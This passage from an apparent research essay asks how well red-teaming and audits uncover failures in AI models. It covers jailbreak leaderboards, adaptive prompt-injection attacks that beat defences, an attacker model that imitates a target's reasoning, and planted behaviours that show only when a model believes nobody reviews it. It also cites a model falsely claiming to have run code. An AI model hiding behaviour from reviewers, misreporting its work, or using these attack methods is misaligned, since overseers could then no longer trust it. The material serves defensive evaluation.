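These percentages apply to real systems only if planted flaws are about as hard to find as natural ones. In software, planted flaws can be much easier to find. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2021) tested eight fuzzers, programs that feed altered inputs to software until it crashes. Using more than 80 years of processor time, the fuzzers together found 828 of the 978 bugs (85%) planted in 16 test versions of ten open-source programs. The programs also contained 50 natural bugs listed in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and the fuzzers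 found none.

Within single programs, too, the fuzzers found a larger share of planted bugs than of natural ones. In tcpdump, which analyses network traffic, they found 59 of the 76 planted bugs and none of the 28 natural ones. In the database SQLite, they found 24 of the 56 planted bugs and none of the 18 natural ones.

Bundt and colleagues think the location of the bugs may explain the difference. Planting tools tend to put bugs in code that runs on most inputs, whereas natural bugs are often in code that rarely runs. Newer planting methods produced bugs that were harder to find, but still easier than natural ones. Selection probably contributed too, because the natural bugs were in released software and had already escaped the developers' own tests. The same would be true of the failures that remain in an AI model after its developer has tested and fixed it.

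The evidence on language models is less direct. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) compared seven training methods for giving small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the methods so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then looked for the quirks with four tools that read or alter a model's internal activity.

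The tools' success still varied widely with the training method. Szablewski and colleagues found that quirks were often harder to detect when they worked them into the data from the model's original training, instead of adding them afterwards as is usual. Their method is closer to how a real flaw might arise. Detection was generally much harder still when they passed the quirk on to a second model by training it on the first model's outputs. Tests on ordinary model organisms may therefore make these tools look better than they are. However, the models had only about a billion parameters, and the comparison did not include auditors who only talk to a model.

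Planting a flaw can also make it artificially hard to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined models that other researchers had trained to decide whether to buy a car according to a hidden rule. The training had also taught the models to answer only "yes" or "no", so when an auditor asked one to explain a decision, it gave no reason. An obvious line of questioning therefore failed because of a limitation that a normal chatbot would not have.

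Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with a gentler method. They then tried the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activity into words. Its results improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. They also found that, among 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge.

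This result and the finding that more realistic planting makes detection harder seem to conflict because they concern different kinds of realism. Szablewski and colleagues varied how the behaviour entered the model, while Wang and colleagues looked at how much damage the training had done. A model organism can be realistic in one respect but not the other, so no single correction would turn a score on planted flaws into a score on natural ones.

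*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested an auditing method on both kinds of flaw. The method briefly trains a model on examples of a suspected behaviour, changing only a small part of its parameters. A model that already has the tendency should pick up the behaviour faster than one that has to learn it from scratch.

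They first planted behaviours that appeared only when the model's instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. Ten standard prompting attacks, with 100 answers each, did not distinguish any of the five models with planted behaviours from a clean one. So planted flaws can be hard to find, at least for testers who don't happen to try the right context. Limited training did distinguish all five from their clean counterparts.

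The natural case was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Other researchers had discovered this through a large automated search for prompts. The search found none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model on all three behaviours, changing 5% of the adjustable parameters. For false claims about running code, the model reached 64% of the score it got when all of those parameters could change, compared with 0% for the other two behaviours.

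The method works only for a behaviour the auditor already suspects, so it can't measure what share of all hidden behaviours an audit would find. Any test on natural flaws is also biased, because it can include only flaws that somebody has found, and those everybody has missed are probably harder to find. If hidden behaviours in language models resemble software bugs, the best AuditBench score of 58% is more likely to overstate than understate the share the same auditor would find in a real system.

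### An expert against random search

Researchers can compare testers even when the total number of flaws is unknown, by having them test the same system. FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard compared random search with one experienced red-teamer this way.

Both drew on the same 67 building blocks: the 23 core strategies, 21 additions such as a persona or an appeal to false authority, 17 ways of encoding or converting the text, and six follow-up messages. The expert decided which additions, encodings and follow-ups to pair with each strategy.

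Timm and colleagues wrote 360 harmful requests as goals for the attacks, 72 in each of five domains. The 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak therefore meant 54 successes out of 72. Half of the requests are for specific technical information, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half are less technical but openly harmful.

Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues screened the attacks first. They tried each one on eight requests per domain and dropped it for that model and domain if it succeeded on fewer than four. They then tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests and used the full set of 72 only for those that succeeded at least half the time. An attack that works on 80% of requests has only about a 1% chance of failing the first round, so the screening probably discarded few universal jailbreaks.

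| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Rate | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 6.3% | 385 | 77.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 1.8% | 231 | 46.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

At these rates, a random searcher would need to try about 16 attacks on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and about 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone working through the expert's attacks in random order would need one or two for Grok and about two for Gemini. The expert's jailbreaks also more often worked in three or more domains, whereas those from random search tended to work in only one.

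The choice of tester also changes how far apart the models appear. Grok's rate was 3.5 times Gemini's under random search, but only 1.7 times under expert search. A rate can't exceed 100%, so the gap has to narrow as the tester gets better. Odds, the number of successes per failure, have no such ceiling, and the expert's odds were about 50 times those of random search on Grok and 47 times on Gemini. The expert seems to have had about the same advantage on both models, which fits with the attacks not being tailored to either.

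Much of that advantage came from knowing which building blocks work. The expert used blocks with a good track record throughout and left out those that seemed unpromising. The random attacks combined blocks without regard to quality, so they can be used to check these choices. Timm and colleagues found that the five blocks the expert favoured most strongly, compared with random search, all raised the success rate of random attacks, while five that the expert left out made little difference or lowered it. A program that tracked how well each block did during the random search could have learned some of the same preferences.

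The comparison leaves out other parts of an expert's skill. The expert specified all 500 attacks as fixed recipes, and Timm and colleagues excluded methods that repeatedly adjust an attack in response to the model's answers. A red-teamer would normally revise the attack after each refusal.

The random search also does not represent an unskilled attacker, because it uses a toolkit that FAR.AI's team prepared. The team collected techniques from research papers, code repositories and online communities, then rewrote and tested them because developers tend to block prompts that circulate widely. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, someone using this toolkit at random would need to spend about $58 to break Grok 4.5. An attacker with a good toolkit therefore has little to gain from hiring an expert to break a weakly defended model.

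Timm and colleagues sent each request ten times without any jailbreak, a test that better represents an unskilled attacker. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 180 technical requests at least once. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. None of the models answered any of the 180 openly harmful requests.

### Whether the expert found different weaknesses

More skilled testers might find the same failures faster, or find failures that others would never reach. The difference matters to a developer deciding whether to pay for experts or for more hours of cheap testing. Timm and colleagues favour the first possibility. They ranked the ten combinations of the two weaker models and five domains by average attack success rate, once for random search and once for the expert. The rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean identical orders.

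A correlation this high among ten pairs is unlikely to be due to chance, but the experiment's design would tend to produce one. The expert and the random search both had to choose from the same 67 building blocks and spread their attacks evenly over the same 23 core strategies, so an expert who knew of a completely different kind of attack could not have used it.

The correlation also compares whole domains, so it can't identify individual failures. For example, random search might break Grok's safeguards on explosives mainly with fictional documents, while the expert does so mainly with false claims of authority. Both would record a high success rate for explosives, and the correlation would be high even though they had exploited different failures.

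A general difference between the two models could account for much of the correlation. If all five Grok domains ranked above all five Gemini domains in both searches, and the order within each model was random, the expected rank correlation would still be 0.76. The actual results don't split this cleanly by model, since random search found no universal jailbreak in biology on either one. But a domain that is well defended on both models also raises the correlation, because it will rank low whichever search is used.

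Both searches also used the same automated judge, which missed 33% of real jailbreaks in biology and 11% in cyber. These misses make biology look safer than it is in both sets of results, which makes the two rankings more similar.

The most important gap is that Timm and colleagues restricted the correlation to Grok and Gemini, leaving out the two stronger models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither search found a universal jailbreak for those two, so the expert's knowledge of public techniques made no difference to the count. Yet the UK AI Security Institute's red team, which could develop its own attacks, reportedly found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch. OpenAI may have improved the safeguards between those tests and FAR.AI's, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that experts are most likely to find something different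 on well-defended models, where known techniques no longer work.

The 0.93 is therefore good evidence that random search can show which domains of a weakly defended model need attention, but it does little to show that experts have nothing else to find. To test that, FAR.AI would have to let several experts write their own attacks and check how many of the underlying failures the random search had also found. This would also show how much experts differ from one another, which an experiment with a single expert can't.

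## How the testing method changes what is found

FAR.AI's expert search and random search used the same toolkit, which limited what either could find. Every testing method has limits like this, and more testing time doesn't remove them.

A fixed test set is a list of attacks that worked on some earlier system. It takes little effort to run and repeat, and it can show that an old failure has returned, but it rarely exposes a new one. Randomly recombining parts of known attacks can produce combinations that nobody has tried, but it can't introduce new parts. An adaptive attacker, whether a person or a program, uses the target's response to each attempt to revise the next one, so it can find the weaknesses of a particular system.

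Developers can also train a language model to attack by rewarding it for each success. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using this approach to test the company's browser agent. A trained attacker applies what it learned to new targets, but it tends to look for the kinds of failure its training rewarded. A human expert works more slowly but can look beyond the test's original scope, for instance by noticing that an agent also reads calendar invitations and placing an attack in one.

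Open competitions pool the ideas of many people, although the rules and prizes steer everyone towards the same goals. In a one-month contest, participants launched 1.8 million prompt injection attacks on agents built on 22 models, and more than 60,000 succeeded (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*).

### Twelve defences under fixed and adaptive attack

The clearest evidence that fixed tests overstate security is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, after testing them with fixed lists of attacks or with automated attacks not tailored to the defence. The team tailored its attacks to each defence and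 succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

One of the defences, MetaSecAlign, is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist prompt injection. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks for AI agents, had a reported success rate of 2% against it. Adaptive search raised the rate to 96%. Against Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to stop jailbreaks, a trained attacker succeeded every time.

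In each round of the adaptive search, a language model proposes a batch of attacks, the program tries them on the defended system, and a second model rates each result from 1 to 10. The first model then receives some of the earlier attempts, with their ratings and the system's responses, and tries to improve on them. Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 queries per scenario, but the median for successful searches was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defence.

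They ran the search on 80 AgentDojo scenarios and compared it with a single ready-made attack from the benchmark. The results for two of the models they tested were:

| Defence | What it does | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
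| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | Screens text with a detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a detector | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | Screens text with a detector | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | Screens text with a detector | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

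The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so it could not show whether any defence helped. Under adaptive search, Spotlighting cut the attack success rate on this model from 75% to 47%. That may be a real benefit, but Nasr and colleagues found that results varied a lot between runs, and Spotlighting made little difference on the other three models they tested. PIGuard did well on both models, but with it Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence.

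How much attackers know about a defence also affects how often they beat it. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search beat MELON in 76% of scenarios when the attacking model had no information about how MELON worked, and in 95% when it had a full description. A developer who doesn't tell its own red team how a defence works may therefore underestimate how often attacks would succeed if the design leaked.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with ample computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how many resources it would take. Their results are evidence against the claimed success rates, but they don't show that the defences are useless against casual attackers. The team regards detectors as a useful but limited layer of protection.

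### The indirect prompt injection challenge

The results of fixed tests also depend on which systems the attacks came from. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect is, using data from a three-week public competition in late 2025. The security company Gray Swan AI ran the competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

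The competition had 41 scenarios, including four from a pilot round that was excluded from the final results. In each scenario, an agent doing a task for a user, such as checking email or fixing code, read content that the attacker partly controlled. The attacker had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, give the user no sign in its final answer that anything was wrong.

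The conditions favoured attackers. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which action to trigger, and the organisers asked vendors to switch off any extra filters. Most of the models also ran without extended reasoning.

Attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5, a 17-fold difference. But they succeeded at least once against Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted and against Opus in 13, less than a threefold difference.

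Neither figure is a count of distinct failures. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so participants could reword a working attack and resubmit it. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from the same participant, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues sorted all the attempts into just 27 strategies. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, without the flattening typical of a discovery curve, but because attacks could be resubmitted, this does not mean that participants kept finding new failures.

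The researchers then reran a sample of 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other competition models. Almost none of the 276 attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker open-weight model, worked on Opus. A fixed test set built from the Qwen attacks would have given Opus a nearly perfect score, even though participants broke it in 13 scenarios.

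The 95 attacks that Dziemian and colleagues released publicly are an extreme case, because they chose only attacks that had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. Testing those closed models with this set should therefore give a success rate of about zero, even though participants had broken all of them with other attacks.

### A model trained to attack

In July 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Red, an attacker model for internal use that specialises in prompt injection. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that they started from GPT-5.5 and trained it with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its main models.

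GPT-Red learns to attack through self-play against several defender models, which learn at the same time. In each round, the training program chooses a task, a defender and a goal for GPT-Red, such as getting the defender to reveal private data. GPT-Red may change one piece of content that the defender will read, such as a search result, and can try drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. Automated checks reject attacks that change something a real attacker could not control. GPT-Red earns a reward if the final attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing its task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find others.

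The choice of defenders affects the variety of attacks. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against nine different models, it learned to look for each model's weaknesses. Attacks that worked on one model did not always work on the others.

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI recreated the indirect prompt injection challenge with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and humans in 13%, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026). Wallace and colleagues describe the same comparison using average attack success rates, a different measure.

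The competition data suggest that the 13% is the average success rate of human attacks, rather than the share of scenarios that participants broke between them. The sample of 2,679 attacks includes 109 that beat GPT-5.1, with no more than nine from any one scenario, so participants must have broken the model in at least 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted (35%). The share that participants broke could be as low as 13% only if OpenAI's copy left out many of these scenarios. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack per scenario without testing it first.

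On this reading, OpenAI compared GPT-Red, a program that could refine its attacks, with the average of many people's attacks. The result is strong evidence that GPT-Red outperforms a typical participant, but an average can't show whether it broke more scenarios than all the participants together.

A smaller experiment gives a fairer comparison, though between two programs. Wallace and colleagues had GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 attack a coding agent on ten tasks that involved extracting sensitive data. Both attackers could move between tasks and apply what they had learned, and each made three independent runs. The researchers plotted the number of successful attacks against the amount of text the attacker had generated. The two did about equally well on the easier tasks, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept making progress.

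GPT-5.5's discovery curve flattened because of its limits as an attacker, and more time might not have overcome them. A team with only GPT-5.5 might have taken the flat curve as evidence that the remaining tasks were secure. Ten tasks and three runs are too few to estimate how large GPT-Red's advantage is in general.

Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than human red-teamers at everything, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. The way it works makes this plausible. In one demonstration, GPT-Red manipulated an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office into slashing prices and cancelling another customer's order. But people had chosen the target and the three objectives, and supplied a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red has also had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks than on text-based prompt injection.

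### Comparing people and programs at equal budgets

Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that people find more failures than automated search does. Besides running the search, they held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Of the 29 scenarios used in both, the search succeeded in 20 (69%), while every scenario had at least one successful participant.

The comparison was far from equal, however, because the search had one run of up to 800 queries per scenario, whereas up to several hundred people tried each one. Nasr and colleagues expect repeated runs to help the search significantly. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. So the participants as a group clearly beat the search, but the typical participant may not have.

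Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared testing methods with equal query budgets and found that their automated program did much better than people. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, for six types of failure, including leaking data, misusing tools and deliberately underperforming. The program found 47 validated vulnerabilities and three human experts found 12, hence the paper's claim of a 3.9 times higher discovery rate. An existing automated method found 23, ready-made templates 18 and random prompts 5.

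These are counts of distinct vulnerabilities, not successful attempts, but Wei and colleagues don't say when two prompts count as the same vulnerability. They also count some doubtful cases, such as personal data the model made up, which they classify as data exfiltration because realistic fakes can mislead people. Experts looking for real leaks might not have reported invented data. The program had another advantage because its designers also chose the categories and built the detector.

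The same number of queries also takes a person far longer than a program. Wei and colleagues' program can process about 120 prompts a minute, so 1,000 would take it about eight minutes, while a person who spent two minutes on each would need 33 hours. If the experts used their full allowance, the program's lead would be much larger at equal time than at equal queries. But the experts, typing by hand, may have stopped well before that maximum, in which case their 12 findings understate what they could have found.

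No single measure of effort is fair to every method. Limiting queries removes a program's speed advantage, and limiting time penalises people for thinking. A developer deciding what to buy can better compare methods by their cost in money, provided that it includes building the program and checking its results. Wei and colleagues put the program's cost at about $12.50 per vulnerability, but this covers only computing and model access.

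### What one method finds and another misses

Even a fair comparison of totals does not show whether one method can replace another. In Wei and colleagues' study, the program found 47 vulnerabilities and the experts found 12. If the program's 47 include all 12 of the experts', the experts added nothing. If they include none of them, the combined total is 59, and a team that relied on the program alone would miss about a fifth. The study's counts for each category are compatible with either possibility.

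Searches that find similar numbers of vulnerabilities can also differ widely in the categories they cover. When Wei and colleagues stopped requiring their program to cover every category, it found 44 vulnerabilities, three fewer than before, but these were concentrated in two of the six categories.

A developer should choose a second testing method for how many failures it finds that the first missed. Suppose a system has 100 failures and a trained attacker model finds 60. Another automated method finds 50, but 48 of those are already known. A group of experts finds only 20, but all of them are new. Adding the second automated method raises the share found from 60% to 62%, while adding the experts instead raises it to 80%.

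Nasr and colleagues' 29 shared scenarios provide some data on overlap. People succeeded in all 29, including nine where the automated search failed. These are scenarios rather than individual failures, though, so as with FAR.AI's domain rankings, the two methods may have succeeded for different reasons. Nasr and colleagues did look through the automated search's attacks, and at a glance saw no completely new strategy.

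There is also slight evidence that GPT-Red and human attackers find some of the same failures. One of GPT-Red's most effective strategies was to write text that imitates the target model's reasoning, so that the model mistakes it for its own. Wallace and colleagues say this strategy was new when GPT-Red discovered it, although other researchers found it at about the same time. It also had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies in the human competition, at 4.3% of attempts. People and a trained attacker can evidently arrive at the same idea, but a category this broad may cover many separate failures, and most of the other strategies were nearly as successful.

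These comparisons don't show how many failures both methods found and how many only one found. To find out, researchers would have to run both methods on the same unchanged system, with the same goals and a recorded budget. Someone who didn't know which method produced each success would then have to sort the successes by cause. The resulting counts could also help estimate how many failures both methods missed. OpenAI may already have much of the data it needs, because the competition's organisers shared with each company the human attacks on its models, and GPT-Red has attacked GPT-5.1 in the same scenarios.

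## Estimating how many failures were missed

When two teams test the same system separately, the overlap between their findings is a clue to how many failures both missed. The more of team B's findings team A has also found, the fewer other failures there probably are within their reach. Biologists estimate animal populations this way, and software engineers have borrowed their formulas.

### Capture–recapture

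Suppose team A finds 30 failures and team B finds 24, and 12 are common to both. Team B has found 12 of team A's 30 failures, or 40%. If it has also found 40% of the failures that team A missed, its 24 findings are 40% of the total, and the total is 60:

estimated total = (A's findings × B's findings) / findings in common = 30 × 24 / 12 = 60

Together the teams have found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 failures, or 70% of the estimated total. This estimate is imprecise because the numbers are small. The usual formula for sampling error gives a 95% confidence interval of about 42 to 75 total failures, so the teams may have found anywhere from 56% to 100% of them.

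The method assumes that the set of failures stays the same, that the teams work independently and that all failures are equally easy to find. Teams that use the same tricks are not working independently. Suppose the true total is 60, but both teams start from the same published jailbreaks and so have 20 findings in common instead of 12. The estimate falls to 30 × 24 / 20 = 36. The teams have found only 34 distinct failures, or 57% of the true total, but the estimate implies that they have found 94%.

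Differences in how hard failures are to find also make the estimate too low, even when the teams work independently. In the earlier example, a system has 20 easy failures and 80 hard ones. If two independent teams each test it for ten days, each can expect to find about 22 failures. Both teams will find about 16 of the same failures, nearly all of them easy. The estimated total is 29, when the true total is 100.

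Capture–recapture was first used in software inspection in 1992, according to Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Several inspectors read the same document, and a defect that two of them report counts as recaptured. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, tested the method on real inspections of requirements documents. They compared models that let defects vary in how hard they are to find, inspectors vary in ability, both or neither. The estimates tended to be too low, and no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. They recommended an estimator that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

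If the estimates are usually too low, they can be scaled up. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam proposed a correction based on past experience and found that it helped. Briand and colleagues had less success when they calibrated their models using the errors from other inspections. They identified theoretical limits to this approach, which their data confirmed. A correction learned from one set of defects is reliable only if the next set is about as hard to find. Ahrefors and colleagues concluded that researchers had mostly evaluated the method and that the field needed experience of using it.

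In *The Undiscovered*, Dan Geer (2015) proposed estimating how many security vulnerabilities remain undiscovered by hiring three or more firms to attack the same target independently and comparing their findings. He wanted to settle the security writer Bruce Schneier's question of whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Fixing one is a real improvement if a program has six, but makes no measurable difference if it has 6,000. Geer knew of nobody who had tried this method on undiscovered vulnerabilities.

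Geer also described a variant for cases where developers fix each finding before the next test. If a first hunt finds n₁ failures and a second hunt of equal effort finds n₂, then

estimated original total = n₁² / (n₁ − n₂)

Aggarwal and Singh, in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, revive the idea for HackerOne, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes. In the first of two hypothetical cases, two human teams find 80 vulnerabilities and then 60, which gives an estimated total of 320. In the second, an AI system finds 800 and then 720, which gives 8,000. They use the contrast to illustrate that vulnerabilities were always dense and that earlier methods could not reach most of them. If so, the estimate of 320 covered only what the human teams could find. The larger estimate is also uncertain because it depends on a small difference between two large numbers. The second hunt could easily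 have found 40 more or 40 fewer by chance, which would have changed the estimate to 16,000 or about 5,300.

Software reliability growth models apply similar reasoning to a whole history of failures. In Goel and Okumoto's classic 1979 version, the expected number of failures found by time t is a × (1 − e^(−bt)), where a is the total and b is the rate at which testing exposes each failure. Engineers fit a and b to the record, then subtract the failures already found from a to estimate how many remain. Nielsen and Landauer fitted the same single-rate curve to usability tests, and here too it levels off too early when some failures are much harder to find than others.

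### Chao's lower bound

The statistician Anne Chao derived a lower bound on the total that does not require two separate teams. It uses a record of how often each failure came up. Let S be the number of distinct failures found, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice:

total ≥ S + f₁² / (2 × f₂)

Suppose 100 reports describe 40 distinct failures, of which 20 appear once and 8 appear twice. The formula adds 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 unseen failures, for a total of at least 65. The testers have therefore found at most about 62% of the failures.

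The formula follows if reports arrive independently and failure i is reported λ_i times on average. That failure goes unseen with probability e^(−λ_i), appears once with probability λ_i × e^(−λ_i), and appears twice with probability λ_i² × e^(−λ_i) / 2. Adding these probabilities over all failures gives the expected values of f₀, f₁ and f₂, the numbers of failures seen zero times, once and twice. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these expected values satisfy f₁² ≤ f₀ × 2f₂, so f₀ is at least f₁² / (2f₂), with equality only when every failure is equally easy to find. If difficulty varies, the true total is higher than the bound implies.

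The guarantee is for expected counts, so a single estimate can exceed the true total. The guarantee can also fail if the samples are not independent. Böhme (2018) provides an example from automated software testing in *STADS* ("Software Testing and Analysis as Discovery of Species"). He treats each input that a fuzzer generates as an animal, and the path that the input takes through the program as its species.

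Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on an image-processing library for a week. After 12 hours it had found 4,944 paths, including 447 that only one input had taken and 70 that exactly two had taken. From these counts, Chao's formula, which is meant to give a lower bound, puts the total at about 6,371 paths, so AFL seemed to have found 78% of them. But by the end of the week it had found only 5,392, and the estimated total had dropped to 5,408, so the early bound was almost certainly too high. AFL chooses what to try next partly by what has worked so far, whereas the formula assumes independent draws from an unchanging distribution. A human red-teamer who follows up a promising trick also violates this assumption.

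Chao's formula is one of many estimators. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) compares 12 estimators of the total coverage a fuzzer could reach.

### The Good–Turing estimate

How many failures remain is a different question from how often anyone will run into them. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on the second kind of question while breaking codes in the Second World War. If n is the number of reports, their estimate is

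chance that the next report is of a new failure ≈ f₁ / n

In the example of 100 reports with 20 failures seen once, the chance that the next report describes a new failure is about 20%. If we set aside one of the 100 reports at random, the chance that its failure is absent from the other 99 is 20 in 100, because this is true only of the 20 reports whose failures appear once. The formula therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the chance of a new failure after 99 reports, and the chance after 100 is the same or slightly lower.

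Böhme uses the estimate to decide when to stop a fuzzer. After AFL had run for 12 hours and generated 63.6 million inputs, the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million (447 divided by 63.6 million). At AFL's speed, that meant a new path roughly every 96 seconds. After 24 hours, the expected wait had risen to 15 minutes. AFL's own display gave the opposite impression because it shows the time since the last new path, which was almost 18 minutes at 12 hours and 31 seconds at 24 hours.

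An input that exposes a new vulnerability also counts as a new species in this scheme, so the chance that the next input finds a new species is an upper limit on the chance that it exposes a new vulnerability. In tests on six programs, Böhme found that the estimates had reasonably low bias and became more accurate as fuzzing continued.

The system with 20 easy and 80 hard failures shows why the Good–Turing estimate can succeed where estimates of the total fail. Suppose each team records every failure it comes across each day, including those it already knows. The expected counts then give these results:

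| | After 10 days | After 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Failures found by one team, out of 100 | 22 | 52 |
| Total according to capture–recapture, with two independent teams | 29 | 82 |
| Chao's lower bound, from one team's daily records | 29 | 100 |
| Chance that the next report is new, according to Good–Turing | 21% | 5.5% |
| True chance that the next report is new | 18% | 5.5% |

After ten days, few of the hard failures have appeared, so neither estimate of the total properly accounts for them. The Good–Turing estimate is close because it depends only on how often the missing failures come up, which is seldom. By day 100, all the easy failures have appeared many times and the hard ones are all equally hard to find, so Chao's formula works well. A real system would probably also have failures too rare to have appeared even by then.

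### A proposed upper bound on what users will meet

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the Good–Turing estimate to the decision to release software. They treat each beta-test report as a random draw from the user population. They argue that the share of reports describing a defect seen only once is a conservative upper bound on the chance that a user will encounter a defect that testing missed.

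The argument treats every defect seen once as coming from an endless supply of defects that each appear only once. Under this model, f₁/n is the most likely value for the chance that a test reveals a defect from that supply. But some defects seen once are ordinary ones that could have recurred, so the estimate tends to be too high. This makes it an upper bound on average, but a developer releasing one product needs a bound that holds for that product.

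Their simulation drew samples of 25 reports from a population of 20 equally common bugs. The estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value 27.7%, consistent with the argument. But the estimate understated the risk in 47% of the samples. With 50 reports per sample, it did so in 43%.

With 100 reports the figure rises to 89%, but almost entirely because all 20 bugs had already appeared in about 89% of the samples. The true value in those samples was zero, so the estimate could not be too low. In the remaining samples at least one bug was missing, so the true value was at least 5%. The estimate could reach 5% only if five or more of the other bugs had appeared exactly once. That hardly ever happens in 100 reports, so the estimate was almost always too low when a bug was still missing.

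A developer who wants a bound for a single release has to add a margin for sampling error, as Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, calculated how large the typical error can be in the least favourable case: about 16 percentage points with 25 reports and 2.5 with 1,000. A margin that is guaranteed to cover 95% of samples is larger. One such guarantee, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses for a different purpose, puts the error at no more than

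1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(80) / n)

For 1,000 reports this is 16 percentage points. For 25 reports it is more than 100, so it rules nothing out.

The estimate is also zero whenever no defect is reported exactly once. Suppose one defect accounts for 90% of encounters and another for the remaining 10%. Ten reports have a 35% chance of all describing the first defect. The estimate would then be zero, although one encounter in ten involves a defect that nobody has reported.

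Even a perfect estimate would need some interpretation, because every draw in the simulation is an encounter with a bug, whereas most users of real software may never encounter one. If 2% of users encounter a bug and 20% of these encounters involve an undiscovered one, any given user has about a 0.4% chance of encountering an undiscovered bug.

Repairs cause a more serious problem. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that the bound also covers defects hidden behind others, such as a bug on a page that nobody can reach because the sign-in screen crashes. The bound does cover them in the software as it stands, because no more users can reach the hidden bug than reach the crash. But once developers fix the crash, everyone who used to encounter it may encounter the hidden bug instead. The estimate leaves these users out if testers reported the crash more than once, because it counts only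 defects with a single report.

### The case for using these estimators on AI red teams

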